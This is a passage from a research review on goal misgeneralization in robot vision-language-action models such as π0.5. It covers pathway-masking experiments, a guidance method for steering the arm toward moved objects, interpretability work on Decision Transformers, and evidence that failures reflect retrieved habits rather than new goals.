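This conflict doesn't appear in ordinary tests because the object is where it was in training, so both paths direct the model to the same spot. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct path masked. In a larger repeat, it reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes with the path through the image masked. A high score on familiar scenes therefore can't show which path the model relies on.

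The same masks did not help π0, which went to the old place in 197 of 200 episodes with nothing masked and in 198 with the direct path masked. The two models fail in much the same way, but only π0.5 showed that it could have reached the moved object.

The two paths partly overlap. The word tokens that the action tokens attend to already contain information from the image, and image tokens may also carry information about remembered places. All the tests used simulated scenes and a single robot arm.

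### Strengthening one path and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the masks into a method for steering the arm. Let $v$ be the model's correction to its draft of the next movements. The effect of each path is the difference that masking it makes:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image path masked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct path masked}}$$

The method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, replaces $v$ by

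$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. For $v_g$, it masks only the main camera's access to the names of objects.

Suppose the soup has moved to the right of its old place, and the model's sideways correction is −0.2, towards the left. The correction would be −0.3 without the image path and +0.1 without the direct path, so the image path contributes $v_g = 0.1$ and the direct path contributes $v_d = -0.3$. The guided correction is −0.2 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, towards the soup. Classifier-free guidance on the whole instruction can't turn the correction towards the soup, because it amplifies both effects together. If the two effects simply add up, the correction without any instruction is 0, and guidance with a weight of 1.5 gives −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, further to the left.

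On ten tasks with swapped objects, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% and the share of episodes in which it reached the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%. Success on the original benchmark fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Guidance on the whole instruction left success with swapped objects at 16.4%. When the requested object was the alphabet soup, this guidance reduced the number of episodes in which π0.5 reached it from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper then usually closed first on the butter, which stood where the soup had been.

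Zhang and colleagues chose $a$ and $b$ using tasks that overlap with the evaluation. The success rate still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, on episodes they had not used for that choice. A decision takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

Guided π0.5 reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none, but guidance didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't single out the bottle in the image. With π0, the method produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes. The method can improve a model's ability to find an object only if the model already has some of that ability.

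Since the method changes no weights, π0.5 must already have had the skills for the moved-milk task. That fits the spirit of Shah and colleagues' condition, so the model's failure on that task is a good candidate for goal misgeneralization. There is no such evidence of existing skills for the barbecue sauce task, or for π0 in general, although a little fine-tuning might provide it.

### How return-to-go acts inside a small network

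In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom looked inside a Decision Transformer with one layer and two attention heads. The model received only the current return-to-go and observation. Its task was to reach a green square on a grid while obstacles moved at random. Hitting a wall or an obstacle scored −1 and ended the episode.

Changing the return-to-go mostly switched the agent between distinct behaviors instead of adjusting its return smoothly. When Bloom requested −1, the agent ran into obstacles. At 0 it avoided both the obstacles and the green square, and at 0.9 it went to the square. Between these values, the achieved return followed an S-shaped curve, partly because the training data contained few or no returns in that range.

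To find out what each component did, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without the first attention head, an agent with a target of −1 entered the green square when it approached from above. Without the second, an agent with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles. The return token appears to push the network towards moving forward. When something is in front of the agent, the second head appears to suppress this move by shifting its attention from the return token to the observation.

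Early versions of the agent avoided the green square even when they should have entered it, as if they had the wrong goal. Bloom traced this to an error of perception. The software numbered obstacles 6 and the green square 8, and these values were so close that the network confused the two. Training the network more often on the last step of each recording fixed the problem.

Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, and the network is tiny. For larger Decision Transformers, the evidence is mostly attention patterns. Tanaka and colleagues, for example, found that return tokens received little attention weight. Wang and colleagues report that attention was scattered across the window in two robot tasks, but concentrated on neighbouring steps in their version without the old return tokens.

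### From the name of an object to a place

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) used *activation patching* on three VLAs, including π0.5. This technique copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and measures how the movement changes.

Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. Swann and colleagues copied in the early-layer state of the word "banana" from a run in which the banana was on the left. The arm went right, to where the banana was in the current scene, so this state specified which object to pick up but not where it was. In later layers, they copied in the state of the text tokens from a run with the same instruction but the objects swapped. The arm again went right, to where the apple had been in that run, so the text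 tokens in these layers carried a location. In π0.5, image tokens also carried the location.

The part of the network that generates actions reads this location through only one to three neighbouring layers. A version of MolmoBot that kept only 3 of its 36 connections to the language model succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. The patching covered only the first moment of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions.

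If this account is right, the π models' shortcut is a mistake in translating the choice of object into a location. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar division. Copying states into the part that generates actions sent the arm to the wrong places, while copying them into the vision-language part mostly made it stall. They conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action part holds a movement tied to particular coordinates.

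A goal that researchers can read from a network's internal state may not control what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered the newly requested target from the internal states of policies that often still went for the original object. A model's written plan can also differ from the robot's actions. In *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026), an edit to the internal state of a two-armed robot's model reversed the side named in its plan in 17 runs. The robot never used the arm named in the edited plan; it used the arm named in the instruction in 8 runs and stopped in the other 9.

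### Another goal or a retrieved habit?

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 381 tests of the robot model π0.5 with altered requests or layouts and compared its movements with the training demonstrations. In 69% of the tests, it carried out the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly so, and in only 4% were its movements incoherent. Most failures were therefore competent, but they don't show that the robot was aiming at another goal, because it may have been repeating movements learned in training.

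In nine tests, Chen, Hou and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the object now in the familiar position instead of the one named in the instruction. The arm was therefore using visual feedback to guide its movement rather than repeating fixed coordinates, but the feedback did not change its target.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far such feedback reaches by moving objects different distances and leaving their old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper closed on the requested object first.

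| Distance moved | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 42.5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20–30 cm | 0% | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| Over 30 cm | 0% | 3% | 24% | 50% |

A robot whose goal was the object itself should reach it about equally often anywhere within the arm's range. The steep decline looks more like a familiar movement that vision corrects near the end, but unfamiliar positions could also make the movement harder. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image path's effect with a push towards the object's true position. This raised reaches beyond 30 cm from 50% to 81%, so the arm could get to most of these positions, but the robot completed the task in only 18% of episodes. At long distances, then, the robot both aims at the wrong place and handles the object poorly when it does reach it.

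The effect of extra training also suggests that the robot relies on habits. Chen, Hou and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts, and trained on them in matching pairs. With 400 demonstrations on a real arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In simulation, the robot used the old destination instead of a new one 29 times out of 30 before similar training and 3 times after. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every instruction in that part of the training data had mentioned the bowl. It had learned the distinction in the new demonstrations rather than a general rule to follow instructions.

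"Retrieved habit" is therefore the better description of most of these failures, provided that the habit includes a destination and some ability to correct course. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it can still count as a goal if the robot performs the other task well. The choice of word matters less than what it predicts in the next situation, and four further variations would give different results for a fixed movement, a remembered place and the requested object:

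| Variation | Fixed movement | Remembered place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm starts further to the left | Ends too far left | Reaches the old place | Reaches the object |
| Something blocks the usual route | Runs into it | Goes around it to the old place | Goes around it to the object |
| The object moves and its old place stays empty | Closes on nothing | Closes on nothing | Reaches the object |
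| Someone moves the object during the reach | Continues as before | Continues to the old place | Follows the object |

The first two variations separate a fixed movement from a remembered place, much as the permeable wall separated "move right" from "move to the wall". Zhang's and Chen's groups mainly varied the objects and instructions, so their results provide less evidence about these two. A robot that reached an empty spot by an unfamiliar detour would be much stronger evidence of a goal than one that took its usual route there. Each object needs its own test, since π0.5 found the moved milk with guidance but never learned to find the barbecue sauce.
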